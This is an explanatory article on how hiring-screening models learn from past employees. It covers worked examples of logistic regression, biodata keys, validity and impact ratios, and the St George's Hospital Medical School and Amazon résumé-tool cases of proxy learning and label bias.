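# Proxy learning and feedback loops in algorithmic hiring and screening

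## How a hiring model is built from past employees

Algorithmic hiring uses computer programs, called screening models, to score, rank or filter job applicants, usually before anyone at the employer has read their applications. Some models follow rules written by a recruiter, while others learn their rules from records of people the employer has already hired. A learned model can select for traits that nobody intended, because those traits distinguish the "successful" people in the records. The people it selects then supply the records used to train the next model. Most research on these two problems concerns sex and race, but the same mechanisms might also affect selection for character. If an employer trains a model on its "trusted" staff, the model may measure either honesty or how readily people go along with the boss.

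### One applicant's path

*Key findings*, part of a March 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 graduate trainee roles. A graduate applying to such a scheme fills in a form and attaches a CV. The first screening step is a few yes/no questions, known in the trade as "kill questions", such as whether she has the right to work in the UK and whether she holds the required qualification. A "no" ends the application. The ICO does not count this as a decision about her, because the software only applies a fixed rule, without weighing anything about her.

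The employer's system then searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, and may turn what it finds into a score or a rank, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). Other systems score computer games, written answers or interview transcripts. Each piece of information that the model uses is a *feature*, such as a word in the CV, the number of years in a previous job, or how fast the applicant played a game. If the applicant's score is high, she may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, but if it falls below a set threshold, the system may reject her before a recruiter sees her application.

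Many employers have a person look at a candidate's score before rejecting them, but that person may do very little. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager receives every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. The manager is trained to review all of them, but reads the greens, opens some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as fully automated decisions, even though the manager submits them. Most of the employers it spoke to had described their tools as only supporting decisions.

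So for many applicants, the cut-off decides the outcome. Because the employer never sees how the rejected graduate would have done in the job, it can't tell from its records whether rejecting her was a mistake.

### From past employees to a score

The basic procedure is older than AI. *Biodata* (van Rijn, 1992) describes a version for American public employers in which applicants answer multiple-choice questions about their own history. The questionnaire's designers compare how successful and unsuccessful employees answered the same questions, then give points for the answers that distinguish the two groups. They don't decide the right answers in advance. A learned screening model does the same thing with more features and more computation.

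The employer first chooses past employees as examples, say 400 former trainees. It then gives each one a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Here, 200 are labelled "successful" and 200 "unsuccessful". Suppose 120 of the successful trainees and 80 of the unsuccessful ones had led a student society. The odds of success were then 120 to 80, or 1.5, among society leaders and 80 to 120, or about 0.67, among the rest. The first figure is 2.25 times the second. If society leadership were the only feature, a standard statistical model called logistic regression would give it a weight equal to the natural logarithm of 2.25, about 0.8. The weight would be zero if the successful and unsuccessful groups had included equal numbers of society leaders.

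With many features the program fits all the weights together. It starts from arbitrary values, predicts a label for every past trainee, compares the predictions with the recorded labels, and shifts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, over and over until the error stops falling. After that it can score a newcomer:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the applicant's features, the w's are the fitted weights, and b is a constant. Say b is −1, leading a society has a weight of 0.8, and each year of work experience has a weight of 0.3. An applicant with two years' experience who led a society gets z = −1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.4, and a score of 0.60. An applicant with the same experience who never led a society gets z = −0.4, and a score of 0.40. If the employer sets the cut-off at 0.5, only the applicant who led a society goes through.

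The procedure does not identify *why* society leaders did well. They may be good at organising things, they may come from families that could support unpaid activities, or the managers who judged them may have run societies too. Van Rijn acknowledged that keeping only questions with an understandable link to the job makes the questionnaire easier to defend, but may throw out some of the best predictors merely because nobody knows why they predict.

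Employers also differ in whom they use as examples. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model using the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. Scores range from 0 to 1, and at a cut-off of 0.5 the models gave a negative recommendation to 41.8% of applications on average.

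This comparison differs from the one in van Rijn's questionnaires because the negative examples are people in general, rather than people who failed at the job. A model fitted this way learns what sets the chosen staff apart from other players of the games, which may or may not relate to doing the job well. The samples can also be small. Van Rijn thought that building and checking a scoring key generally took 400 to 1,000 people.

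### Where the labels come from

By 1992 researchers had used biographical questionnaires to predict job performance, staff turnover, training success, career success and honesty. Each of these has to be represented by an outcome that someone has recorded.

| Label | Who produces it | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | The recruiters and managers who chose among earlier applicants | Their habits and preferences |
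| Stayed | The employee, who may leave, and the employer, who may dismiss | Pay, family circumstances, treatment at work |
| Rated highly | The direct supervisor | How well the two get on |
| Promoted | More senior managers | How many posts fell vacant |
| No misconduct recorded | Whoever notices, reports and investigates misconduct | How closely anyone was watching |
| "Trusted" | The managers who hand out access, budgets or sensitive work | Familiarity, and perhaps agreement |

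The label "hired" is the easiest to collect and the furthest from performance, because it records only an earlier selector's judgment. "No misconduct recorded" covers both honest people and dishonest people who were not caught. In most rows, the person who makes the record is senior to the person it describes. Label bias is a systematic difference between a label and the quality it is supposed to represent, and a model fitted to the label will reproduce that difference.

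### Two numbers for judging a screener

Employers and psychologists usually judge a selection score by its *validity coefficient*, the correlation between the score and a later measure of success. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the score and the outcome have no linear relationship. For example, suppose five trainees scored 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 when they applied, and a year later their supervisors rated them 2, 4, 3, 1 and 5, respectively. The average score is 70 and the average rating is 3. Multiplying each trainee's difference from the average score by their difference from the average rating gives 20, −10, 0, −20 and 40, which add up to 30. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for scores and 10 for ratings. The coefficient is 30 divided by the square root of 1,000 × 10, which is 30/100, or 0.30.

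Five people are far too few for a real check. The check also has to use people whose records did not go into building the model, because a scoring key will look good on the employees it was built from. A more basic limit is that the coefficient only measures how closely the score matches the label. If supervisors give high ratings to agreeable people, a score that picks out agreeable people will have a respectable coefficient.

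The *impact ratio* measures something else, namely whether a screener passes some groups less often than others. It is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a model recommends 100 of 200 men (50%) and 35 of 100 women (35%), the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. US guidance treats a value under 0.8 as a warning sign, the "four-fifths rule", provided that chance is an unlikely explanation. The test for chance, as Bommasani and colleagues set it out, divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error and looks for a result of at least 1.96. With the overall rate at 135 of 300, or 0.45, this gives

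0.15 / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5,

which passes. With 40 men and 20 women and the same two rates, the ratio would still be 0.70 but the test would give only 1.1, and the gap could easily be luck.

The official standing of the 0.8 line is now uncertain. The line comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared unlawful on June 9, 2026. The government's personnel agency, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reported that experts still advise employers not to abandon this kind of analysis. The ratio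 is also still as useful as before for describing how a screener affects different groups.

### Trustworthiness and deference

There is no standard number for the difference between being trustworthy and being deferential. Being trustworthy means being honest and reliable in a duty, including when the duty requires opposing a superior. Being deferential means being ready to accept the views and wishes of those in charge, whether or not they are right.

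Suppose an auditor discovers that the finance director has counted next year's sales in this year's accounts. The director asks her to let it go, but she reports the error to the board. She is trustworthy and, on this occasion at least, not deferential. A colleague who kept quiet about the same error at the director's request would be deferential but not trustworthy.

On ordinary days both auditors turn up, do careful work and follow reasonable instructions, so records from those days cannot distinguish them. On the rare day when they act differently, the records may wrongly favor the one who did not oppose the director, if the director fills in the appraisal or decides which auditor to "trust" with the next sensitive job. Statistical analysis of the model cannot establish whether superiors really do mark people down for this kind of opposition, which has to be studied in workplaces.

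### How common such screening is

AI screening is far from universal, according to surveys from outside the software industry. In December 2025 SHRM, an American association of HR professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them. Of these, 39% said their HR departments used AI, 27% said they used it in recruiting, and another 7% planned to bring AI into HR during 2026. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. Recruiting included writing job adverts as well as screening résumés and matching candidates (SHRM, 2026), so the share that screens applicants with AI is presumably below 27%.

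Liu, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel*, likewise found that New Jersey employers made modest use of AI at every phase of hiring. Within the same workplace, use was consistently higher for non-managerial vacancies than for managerial ones. AI is therefore more likely to be used in hiring the employees who will be rated than in hiring the managers who will rate them.

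British graduate recruitment is heavily automated, though mostly by fixed rules. The Institute of Student Employers' survey report, *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), separates systems with preset rules from AI that learns from data. In the survey, 57% of numerical reasoning tests were fully automated, but AI alone handled only 15% of game-based assessments and 8% of other psychometric tests. Of the employers surveyed, 62% expected to use AI in recruitment in future.

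Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work for a much higher figure, that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The figures probably differ because they use different definitions, since a keyword filter is an algorithm but few HR managers would call it AI. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO concluded from talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 that many were probably making fully automated decisions, often without realising it. But those employers had volunteered, and the suitability scores the report described rest on weights that recruiters set for qualities such as adaptability. None of these sources separately counts the models that employers fit to their own past staff, so the number of such models remains unknown.

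### What each kind of evidence can show

Documented cases, such as Amazon's abandoned résumé-scoring tool, can show that a model trained on past decisions went wrong in a real organisation, and sometimes how. They do not indicate how often this happens, because a case usually becomes public only after somebody has noticed a fault and talked about it.

Theory can show what must follow if certain conditions hold, for instance that features reveal a hidden trait and that the labels reward it, but not whether those conditions hold at a given employer. Experiments give more direct evidence of cause and effect. If a researcher changes only the name on a résumé and the score changes, the name caused the change. But the résumés are often invented, and the model being tested may never have been trained on data about any employer's staff.

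Hiring records, such as the roughly four million applications in the pymetrics data, show how systems in use treated real applicants. They seldom show why, and they contain no job performance data for applicants who weren't hired. Workplace studies cover an earlier stage, when supervisors decide whom to rate highly and whom to trust. Those studies don't examine screening models, and the findings about models mostly concern sex and race, so anyone arguing that a trustworthiness score could become a measure of deference has to combine the two.

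## Documented cases: application blanks, St George's and Amazon

### Weighted application blanks

Life insurers were the first employers to use biodata, and van Rijn dates the practice to a 1922 study by Goldsmith on choosing sales staff. By one estimate from 1987, about 75% of the life insurance sales force in the United States and Canada had filled in a biodata questionnaire. Employers called the early versions weighted application blanks ("blank" meant a form with spaces to fill in). The questions went beyond work. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from 1926, suggested asking for the worker's birthplace, his parents' native country, his father's occupation and his number of siblings. Other forms had questions about marital status, height and weight, debts, club memberships or the size of the applicant's home town.

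One of the most common ways of scoring the answers was the "vertical percent method", which the psychologist George England set out in a 1971 handbook. Suppose a chain of shops wants to hire clerks who will stay. It takes 200 clerks who stayed at least a year and 200 who left sooner, and compares how far from the shop each group said they lived.

| Answer | Clerks who stayed | Clerks who left | Difference | Points |
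|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 miles | 50% | 30% | +20 | +1 |
| 2 to 5 miles | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Over 5 miles | 20% | 40% | −20 | −1 |

The chain does the same for every answer to every question, drops the questions that don't separate the two groups, and adds up each applicant's points. The points don't have to rise steadily from the first answer to the last. In one of van Rijn's examples, five possible answers earn 0, −1, 0, +1 and 0, which makes it hard for an applicant to guess the best one. The method scores each answer separately instead of fitting all the weights together, as logistic regression does, so information that two questions share counts twice.

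The resulting list of points, called the scoring key, depends heavily on the outcome the employer chose. In a 1959 study that van Rijn describes, Myers and Errett used 19 biographical questions to predict who should be hired, and later used the same questions to separate dismissed employees from the rest. The two keys were quite different.

The example also shows how a key can penalise a group that the form never asks about. If most of the chain's shops are in white neighbourhoods, black applicants will tend to live further away and lose a point. England warned in his preface that a blank developed on one cultural group would quite probably discriminate against people from a group with a very different background. Van Rijn lists place of residence among the questions that can reveal group membership indirectly, along with home ownership, family income and parents' education.

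But van Rijn also thought that by 1992 the evidence no longer supported England's warning. He thought it applied to early designers who rarely checked their questions for this problem. Reilly and Warech found in a 1990 review that even on those older questionnaires, differences between ethnic groups tended to be smaller than on many tests of cognitive ability. The studies that reported results by ethnic group generally found no major differences. There was less evidence on sex, and it was more mixed. At least two studies found differences between men and women, while several others found few.

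Even a gap smaller than those on ability tests can put a screener below the four-fifths line, especially when there are many applicants for each job. One carefully built questionnaire, for entry-level administrative jobs in the US government, produced a gap of 0.34 standard deviations between black and white employees before its designers removed suspect questions. With a gap of that size, if scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, a cut-off that passes 50% of the higher-scoring group will pass about 37% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.73. If the cut-off passes only 20% of the higher-scoring group, the ratio falls to about 0.59.

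Group comparisons also can't show whether the labels were fair. Van Rijn repeats a 1969 warning that when a key predicts supervisors' ratings, discriminatory stereotypes may have contaminated those ratings.

### Keys that failed and keys that lasted

Biodata usually had some predictive value. A 1988 review of more than 100 studies found median validity coefficients in the .20s and .30s for outcomes such as training success and job performance. Some reviews ranked biodata close to ability tests, but *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier meta-analyses of selection tools had misapplied the standard correction for "range restriction", which is meant to allow for the narrower spread of scores among the people an employer has hired. The revised estimates often differ considerably.

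Individual keys varied far more than the averages suggest. England reported one whose validity fell from .74 to .07 in five years. The share of the variation in the outcome that the score accounted for (the square of its validity) therefore fell from about 55% to 0.5%. But a 1978 study by Brown found a questionnaire that still worked after 38 years.

Chance explains some of the failures. A designer who tries a hundred questions on a small group of employees will find several that separate the successful from the unsuccessful by luck, and those questions will fail on the next group. Gabbard (1988), in *Development of a Weighted Application Blank for the Carryout Clerk Classification*, followed England's procedure to predict turnover among clerks at a large retailer. Her key had a validity of .28 in the sample she built it on and .19 in a new one, where it was no longer statistically significant.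 Keys can also lose validity because the job, the labour market or the employer's idea of success changes, or because applicants learn which answers earn points. Brown credited the 38-year result to questions that the designers kept up to date, a key that stayed secret, and a very large sample of employees.

Pooling data across employers helps too. Rothstein, Schmidt and colleagues (1990) cite a questionnaire that a central research group developed for the life insurance industry. It was valid at many companies, although one study found it somewhat more valid at the better managed ones. Rothstein and colleagues' own keys, built on some 10,000 people from several organisations, also worked at organisations that had contributed no data. In a pool like that, the tastes of one manager or one firm should mostly cancel out, but a taste that managers share everywhere would remain. If they all rated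 agreeable staff a little too highly, a pooled key would reflect that bias quite reliably.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. About 70% of those it interviewed received an offer, so the first reading was the main hurdle. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, who read applications himself, thought a computer could do this screening faster and more consistently. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that he studied how he and his colleagues graded applications and wrote a program to do the same.

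In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants, and the results agreed 90 to 95% of the time. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports the same figure as a correlation, which is a different measure. By either measure the program closely matched the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all of the school's initial selection.

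The label here was the selectors' own grading, so the 1979 test could not show whether the applicants they graded highly made better students or doctors than those they graded poorly would have. Aiming for agreement with the selectors could also reproduce their bias. If they were marking people down for their names, a program that ignored names would probably have agreed with them less often, and Franglen would have had reason to adjust it.

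The selectors at St George's were marking some applicants down. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school's system used surname and place of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum, an official inquiry found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

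Collier (2020), one of the two lecturers who reported the program, recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* walking past an open office door in November 1986 and finding a junior administrator, William Evans, entering applications. At Collier's request, Evans recorded the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When he changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37. Low scores were better, and Evans explained that the first version would get an interview and the second a rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports, 15 for the name and three for being a woman.

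Lowry and Macpherson estimated that up to 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. That is 3% of applicants, but the school interviewed only about 500, so 60 people would have filled 12% of the interview places.

St George's also had a larger share of students with non-European names than most London medical schools, about 12% against 5% at Westminster Medical School. This does not show that the program was fair. The 12% figure came from a survey of students sitting their final examinations between 1982 and 1984, most of whom must have applied before the program took over screening. More fundamentally, as Lowry and Macpherson pointed out, the share of minority students means little without the share among applicants, which nobody had collected. An impact ratio cannot be calculated without it. A school that attracts many minority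 applicants can reject them at a higher rate than white applicants and still end up with more minority students than its neighbours.

St George's is strong evidence of label bias, because the program's weights came from discriminatory past decisions and it repeated that discrimination on every application for about four years. It is weaker evidence of proxy learning, at least in the sense of a model finding a hidden trait by itself, because people at St George's chose surname and birthplace to stand for race. Race then had its own entry on the screen and its own penalty, which anyone with access to the program could have found.

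Several people noticed the discrimination, though Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review, prompted by concern about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, in which staff noticed that name and birthplace affected the score. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The discrimination had entered the program through that data. In 1984 Evans raised the matter, and his line manager told him to keep it confidential, partly so that Collier, who had worked on discrimination for years, would not hear of it.

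After Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, Collier says, most of his colleagues ostracised him and he was told he had lost any chance of a professorship. He later became a professor and received a public apology. This is his own account, written more than 30 years afterwards. Still, if the senior staff had been asked in early 1987 which lecturers they trusted, they would probably have ranked him near the bottom because he had reported something true.

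The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination but did not serve the formal notice that the law allowed. St George's cooperated with the inquiry, tried to contact people it might have discriminated against, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national application form, so that schools could compare the applicants they accepted with those they rejected.

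### Amazon's résumé models

Amazon's tool is the best known of the three cases and the least well documented. Nearly everything public about it comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

According to these people, Amazon began building programs to review résumés in 2014. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen, wanted software that could search the web for people worth recruiting and pick the best few from a pile of résumés. The software gave candidates one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them on some 50,000 terms that appeared in past candidates' résumés.

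By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to programming skills, since most applicants for technical jobs listed them, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

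The Amazon case, as reported, resembles proxy learning much more closely than the St George's case does. Nobody is reported to have told the models which applicants were women, or to have chosen "executed" as a desirable word. The team edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but the sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways of sorting people.

Dastin writes that the models learned from patterns in résumés submitted to Amazon over ten years, most of which came from men. He does not specify the label, an omission that retellings tend to pass over. It may have been "hired" or a recruiter's rating, or there may have been no outcome beyond having applied. This matters because a shortage of women in the data does not, by itself, cause a model to score women lower.

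Suppose the label was "hired", and that 100 of 1,000 past résumés contained the word "women's". If Amazon had hired 10 of those 100 applicants and 90 of the other 900, the odds of being hired would be one to nine in both groups. The word would get a weight of zero, even though nine in ten résumés lacked it. If Amazon had instead hired only five of the 100, the odds would be 5 to 95 with the word and 90 to 810 without it. The odds with the word would be about 0.47 times the odds without it, giving a weight of about −0.75. Under this label, the penalty therefore suggests that something besides male dominance was involved, either a lower hiring rate for women or some other difference between the applicants that the word tracked.

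But suppose the models learned how a typical past applicant differed from people in general, roughly as pymetrics compared current employees with random players of its games. Then the shortage of women alone would have led the models to mark down "women's", even if Amazon's past recruiters had been perfectly fair, because the word would be rarer among the examples than in the comparison group. The article doesn't give enough information to choose between these explanations, so we can't tell whether the models copied biased decisions or only a lopsided pool.

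The tool also seems to have selected candidates poorly. The sources said that it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of work, that its results were close to random, and that Amazon shut the project down after executives lost hope in it. The sources blamed problems with the data, but the number of terms may also have contributed. If a designer tests 50,000 unrelated terms one at a time at the usual 5% threshold, about 2,500 will seem to predict the outcome by chance. This is the same problem that made small biodata keys fail, on a much larger scale, although Dastin doesn't report how many résumés each model learned from.

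Amazon's models were both biased against women and inaccurate, and the article does not establish which fault mattered more to the executives. Amazon therefore did not necessarily abandon a good predictor of job performance because it was unfair to women. The article also does not report the size of the penalty, the share of women the models recommended, or any other data from which to calculate an impact ratio.

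The effect on real applicants is also unclear. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. These accounts could both be true if "evaluate" means something more formal than looking. There is no public evidence that any particular woman lost a job because of the tool. The team had disbanded by the start of 2017, though Amazon kept a much reduced version for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. One source said that a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

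### How cases become public

The public learned of the St George's scandal because Collier happened to pass an open door, and of Amazon's models because five people talked to a reporter. Reporters have much less to write about when a model works fairly, so news coverage probably overstates the share of screening models that fail.

Published research on biodata may underreport failures. Van Rijn notes that most private-sector work on it remained confidential, and companies have little reason to publish a scoring key that stopped working or turned out to penalise a minority. It is also hard to tell how many employers used biodata. It was popular in life insurance, but only one of the 248 personnel directors who answered a 1988 survey was using it at the time.

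Discrimination is also easier to prove when it is written into a program. Investigators could read the fixed rule in Franglen's code, and Collier could change two entries and see how the score changed, which nobody can do with a selection panel. A report covered by The Independent found that 18 of 27 medical schools had "disadvantaged" applicants from ethnic minorities, but it could only describe racial discrimination as a possible, unproven explanation. St George's may have been caught because it had automated its discrimination, while schools with worse records went on reading applications by hand.

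The St George's and Amazon cases are evidence about what a model learns from past decisions. A feedback loop would need at least one more round, in which a second program is trained on people the first had selected, and neither Collier nor Dastin describes such a round.

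## Theory: how a model learns traits it was never given

Amazon's team edited its models to ignore the gendered terms it knew about, but the models could still have used others. Simple arithmetic shows why deleting a word, or even the applicant's sex, may have little effect.

### Two conditions for proxy learning

A screening model learns to select on a hidden trait when the features at least partly predict the trait and people with the trait get the good label more often than people without it. Both conditions are necessary, because the model can't infer the trait from features unrelated to it, and inferring the trait doesn't improve predictions if people with it are no more likely to get the good label. An employer that deletes the trait's column from its records changes neither the labels nor the other features, so both conditions still hold.

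Suppose an employer had 1,000 past applicants, all equally skilled. It hired 160 of the 800 men (20%) and 20 of the 200 women (10%). The model gets the words in each résumé and the label "hired" or "not hired", but not the applicant's sex. The word "women's" appears in half of the women's résumés and none of the men's. Recruiters treated women the same whether or not their résumés contained the word.

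| Résumé | Applicants | Hired | Hire rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "women's" | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Does not contain "women's" | 900 | 170 | 18.9% |

If this word were the only feature, logistic regression would give it a weight of about −0.74. The employer notices and deletes the word. But 60% of the men and 30% of the women used a certain verb, perhaps "executed", which had no effect on anyone's chances either.

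| Résumé | Applicants | Hired | Hire rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the verb | 540 | 102 | 18.9% |
| Does not contain the verb | 460 | 78 | 17.0% |

The model gives the verb a weight of about +0.13 because men use it more often and the employer hired men more often. Candidates now score higher for using a word that has nothing to do with skill and that no recruiter cared about.

When a feature has no link to hiring among men alone or among women alone, as here, the gap it produces is exactly

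gap in hire rate = (share of men among résumés with the feature − share of men among the rest) × (men's hire rate − women's hire rate)

For the verb, this is (0.889 − 0.696) × (0.20 − 0.10), or about 0.019. The difference in the share of men measures how informative the feature is about sex, and the difference in hire rates measures the advantage men have in the labels. Because the formula multiplies them, the gap is zero if either difference is zero. If men and women had used the verb equally often, or if the employer had hired 18% of each, the verb would have had a weight of zero.

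A cut-off can turn a gap of only two percentage points into a large difference in pass rates. If the verb is the only feature and the cut-off falls between the two scores, 60% of men and 30% of women pass. The impact ratio is then 0.50, the same as in the recruiters' decisions.

The labels can also reward a trait that no recruiter preferred. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman (2018) explained Amazon's case this way, saying the tool discriminated because it was asked to find résumés like those of a mostly male workforce.

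### Many weak proxies

A résumé contains hundreds of words, and a model can combine the little information each one carries. Suppose the odds that an applicant is a man start at 4 to 1, and that 20 verbs each appear on 60% of men's résumés and 30% of women's, independently of one another. Each verb that appears doubles the odds, and each missing verb multiplies them by about 0.57 (40% divided by 70%).

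The average man uses 12 of the 20 verbs, and the odds that he is a man are about 186 to 1. The average woman uses six, and the odds that she is a man are about 1 to 10. A model with enough data to learn the pattern will therefore recover nearly all the information in the missing column. It will predict a hire rate of 19.9% for him and 10.9% for her, very close to the 20% and 10% in the records.

The model can also treat women worse than the recruiters did. If the employer passes everyone who uses at least nine of the 20 verbs, about 94% of men and 11% of women get through, an impact ratio of 0.12. The recruiters hired women at half the rate of men, but the cut-off excludes nearly everyone whose résumé looks like a woman's. In real résumés, people who write "executed" may also tend to write "led", so 20 real verbs would reveal less about an applicant's gender than these do.

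*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the term *redundant encoding* for this repetition of information about group membership across other data. As a safeguard, it proposes treating similar people similarly. Somebody sets a distance between every pair of applicants, from 0 if they are alike for the purpose of the job to 1 if they are completely different. The gap between two applicants' chances of selection must not exceed that distance. All 1,000 applicants in the example are equally skilled, so every distance is zero and any weight on the verb breaks the rule.

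The distances are difficult to set. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose one. An employer would have little need for a screening model if it already knew how similar its applicants were in skill.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone agrees that blocking information about protected groups rarely protects them, because other information acts as a proxy. He suggests altering the training data instead of removing a column. In the example, that could mean changing the labels until they no longer favour men, which would remove one of the two conditions.

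### When the label measures something else

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Barocas and Selbst stressed that an employer's choice of label, or target variable, is subjective. Reasonable people will define a "good" employee differently, and each definition may affect protected groups differently. An employer that counts years of service will favour different people from one that counts sales, even if both measures are perfectly accurate.

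Label bias is an additional problem, and a simple way to write it is

recorded label = intended quality + rater's preference + noise

The noise is random error, such as error caused by a supervisor's bad mood on the day of an appraisal, and it averages out over many ratings. The rater's preference remains in the average if it consistently favours some people over others.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use height to explain the difference between random and systematic error. If someone measures a person repeatedly with an accurate ruler, the small errors cancel and the average approaches the person's true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles would give a precise but exaggerated figure for the height difference between the sexes.

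The same happens with appraisals. Say men and women do equally good work, but supervisors rate women 0.3 points lower on average on a five-point scale, and ratings within each sex have a standard deviation of 1. With 50 men and 50 women, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.2, so a typical result would be 0.3 plus or minus 0.4, which is consistent with no gap. With 5,000 of each, the result would be close to 0.3 plus or minus 0.04. The larger sample would lead the employer to rule out a difference of zero, which is the true difference in quality.

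Repeating a measurement can expose random error, but not a consistent bias. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher is unlikely to improve that much in a year, so something was obviously wrong with the score. A supervisor who marked him down by the same amount every year would have produced much more consistent scores and aroused less suspicion.

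Testing the model on new employees doesn't help either if the same supervisors rate them. As Barocas and Selbst told the commission, the model will still appear to perform well on standard validity tests.

To find the bias, researchers need a second measure that does not share it. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health care models that were meant to identify the patients who most needed extra support but predicted future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. In one model, only 18% of the selected patients were black. Researchers uncovered the problem when they compared predicted costs with patients' actual health and found that black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

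Employers rarely have a measure as independent as a medical test. A salesperson's revenue may come close, although managers decide who gets the best clients. It is even harder to find an independent measure of qualities such as trustworthiness.

### Unrepresentative samples and poor features

Label bias is easy to confuse with two other faults, which can harm the same groups even if every label is correct. The first is an unrepresentative sample. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer with many successful younger employees and only a few successful older ones, whose backgrounds are different. A model trained on all of them will mostly learn what distinguishes successful younger employees, and may undervalue the experience that makes an older applicant good at the job.

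More data can fix this if it includes enough older employees and the model can learn different patterns for different ages. But it won't correct the ratings of a supervisor who habitually underrates older staff. Similarly, a model trained on a sample of 500 men and 500 women will still penalize women if the employer hired them at half the rate it hired men.

The remaining fault is that features may describe some people less accurately than others. An employer may rely on the reputation of an applicant's university because the information is free. A skilled graduate of a little-known college then gets the same low score as a weak one. Barocas and Selbst note that members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities at lower rates. A better feature, such as a work sample, could distinguish the two graduates, but it costs money, and employers may decide that the added accuracy isn't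 worth the expense.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, likewise treats errors in measuring features, missing variables and bias in past decisions as separate reasons why predictions fail. An employer could easily have all three problems, and a low impact ratio would not distinguish between them.

A hostile workplace fits none of these categories neatly. It may make its black employees perform worse, or leave sooner, than they would elsewhere. Even if supervisors recorded performance with complete accuracy, the model would still learn to prefer white applicants, because the labels would describe what happened at that workplace rather than what the applicants could do for a decent employer.

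### Proxies that also predict performance

People disagree most about proxies that help predict something the employer legitimately wants. Evolv, a company that sold software for predicting staff turnover, found that one of the best predictors was how far employees lived from work. Distance can also be a good clue to race because of residential segregation. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv left distance out for this reason, while other companies used it.

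Employers want people who will stay, and a long commute is a plausible reason to quit. Ignoring distance would mean more turnover, and a model without it may also turn away people who would have stayed. But using it penalises applicants for where segregation has led them to live. Barocas and Selbst concluded that there is no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must track group membership to be worrying, or how relevant to the job it must be to justify its use. They call such models "too good" because their accuracy exposes a real inequality.

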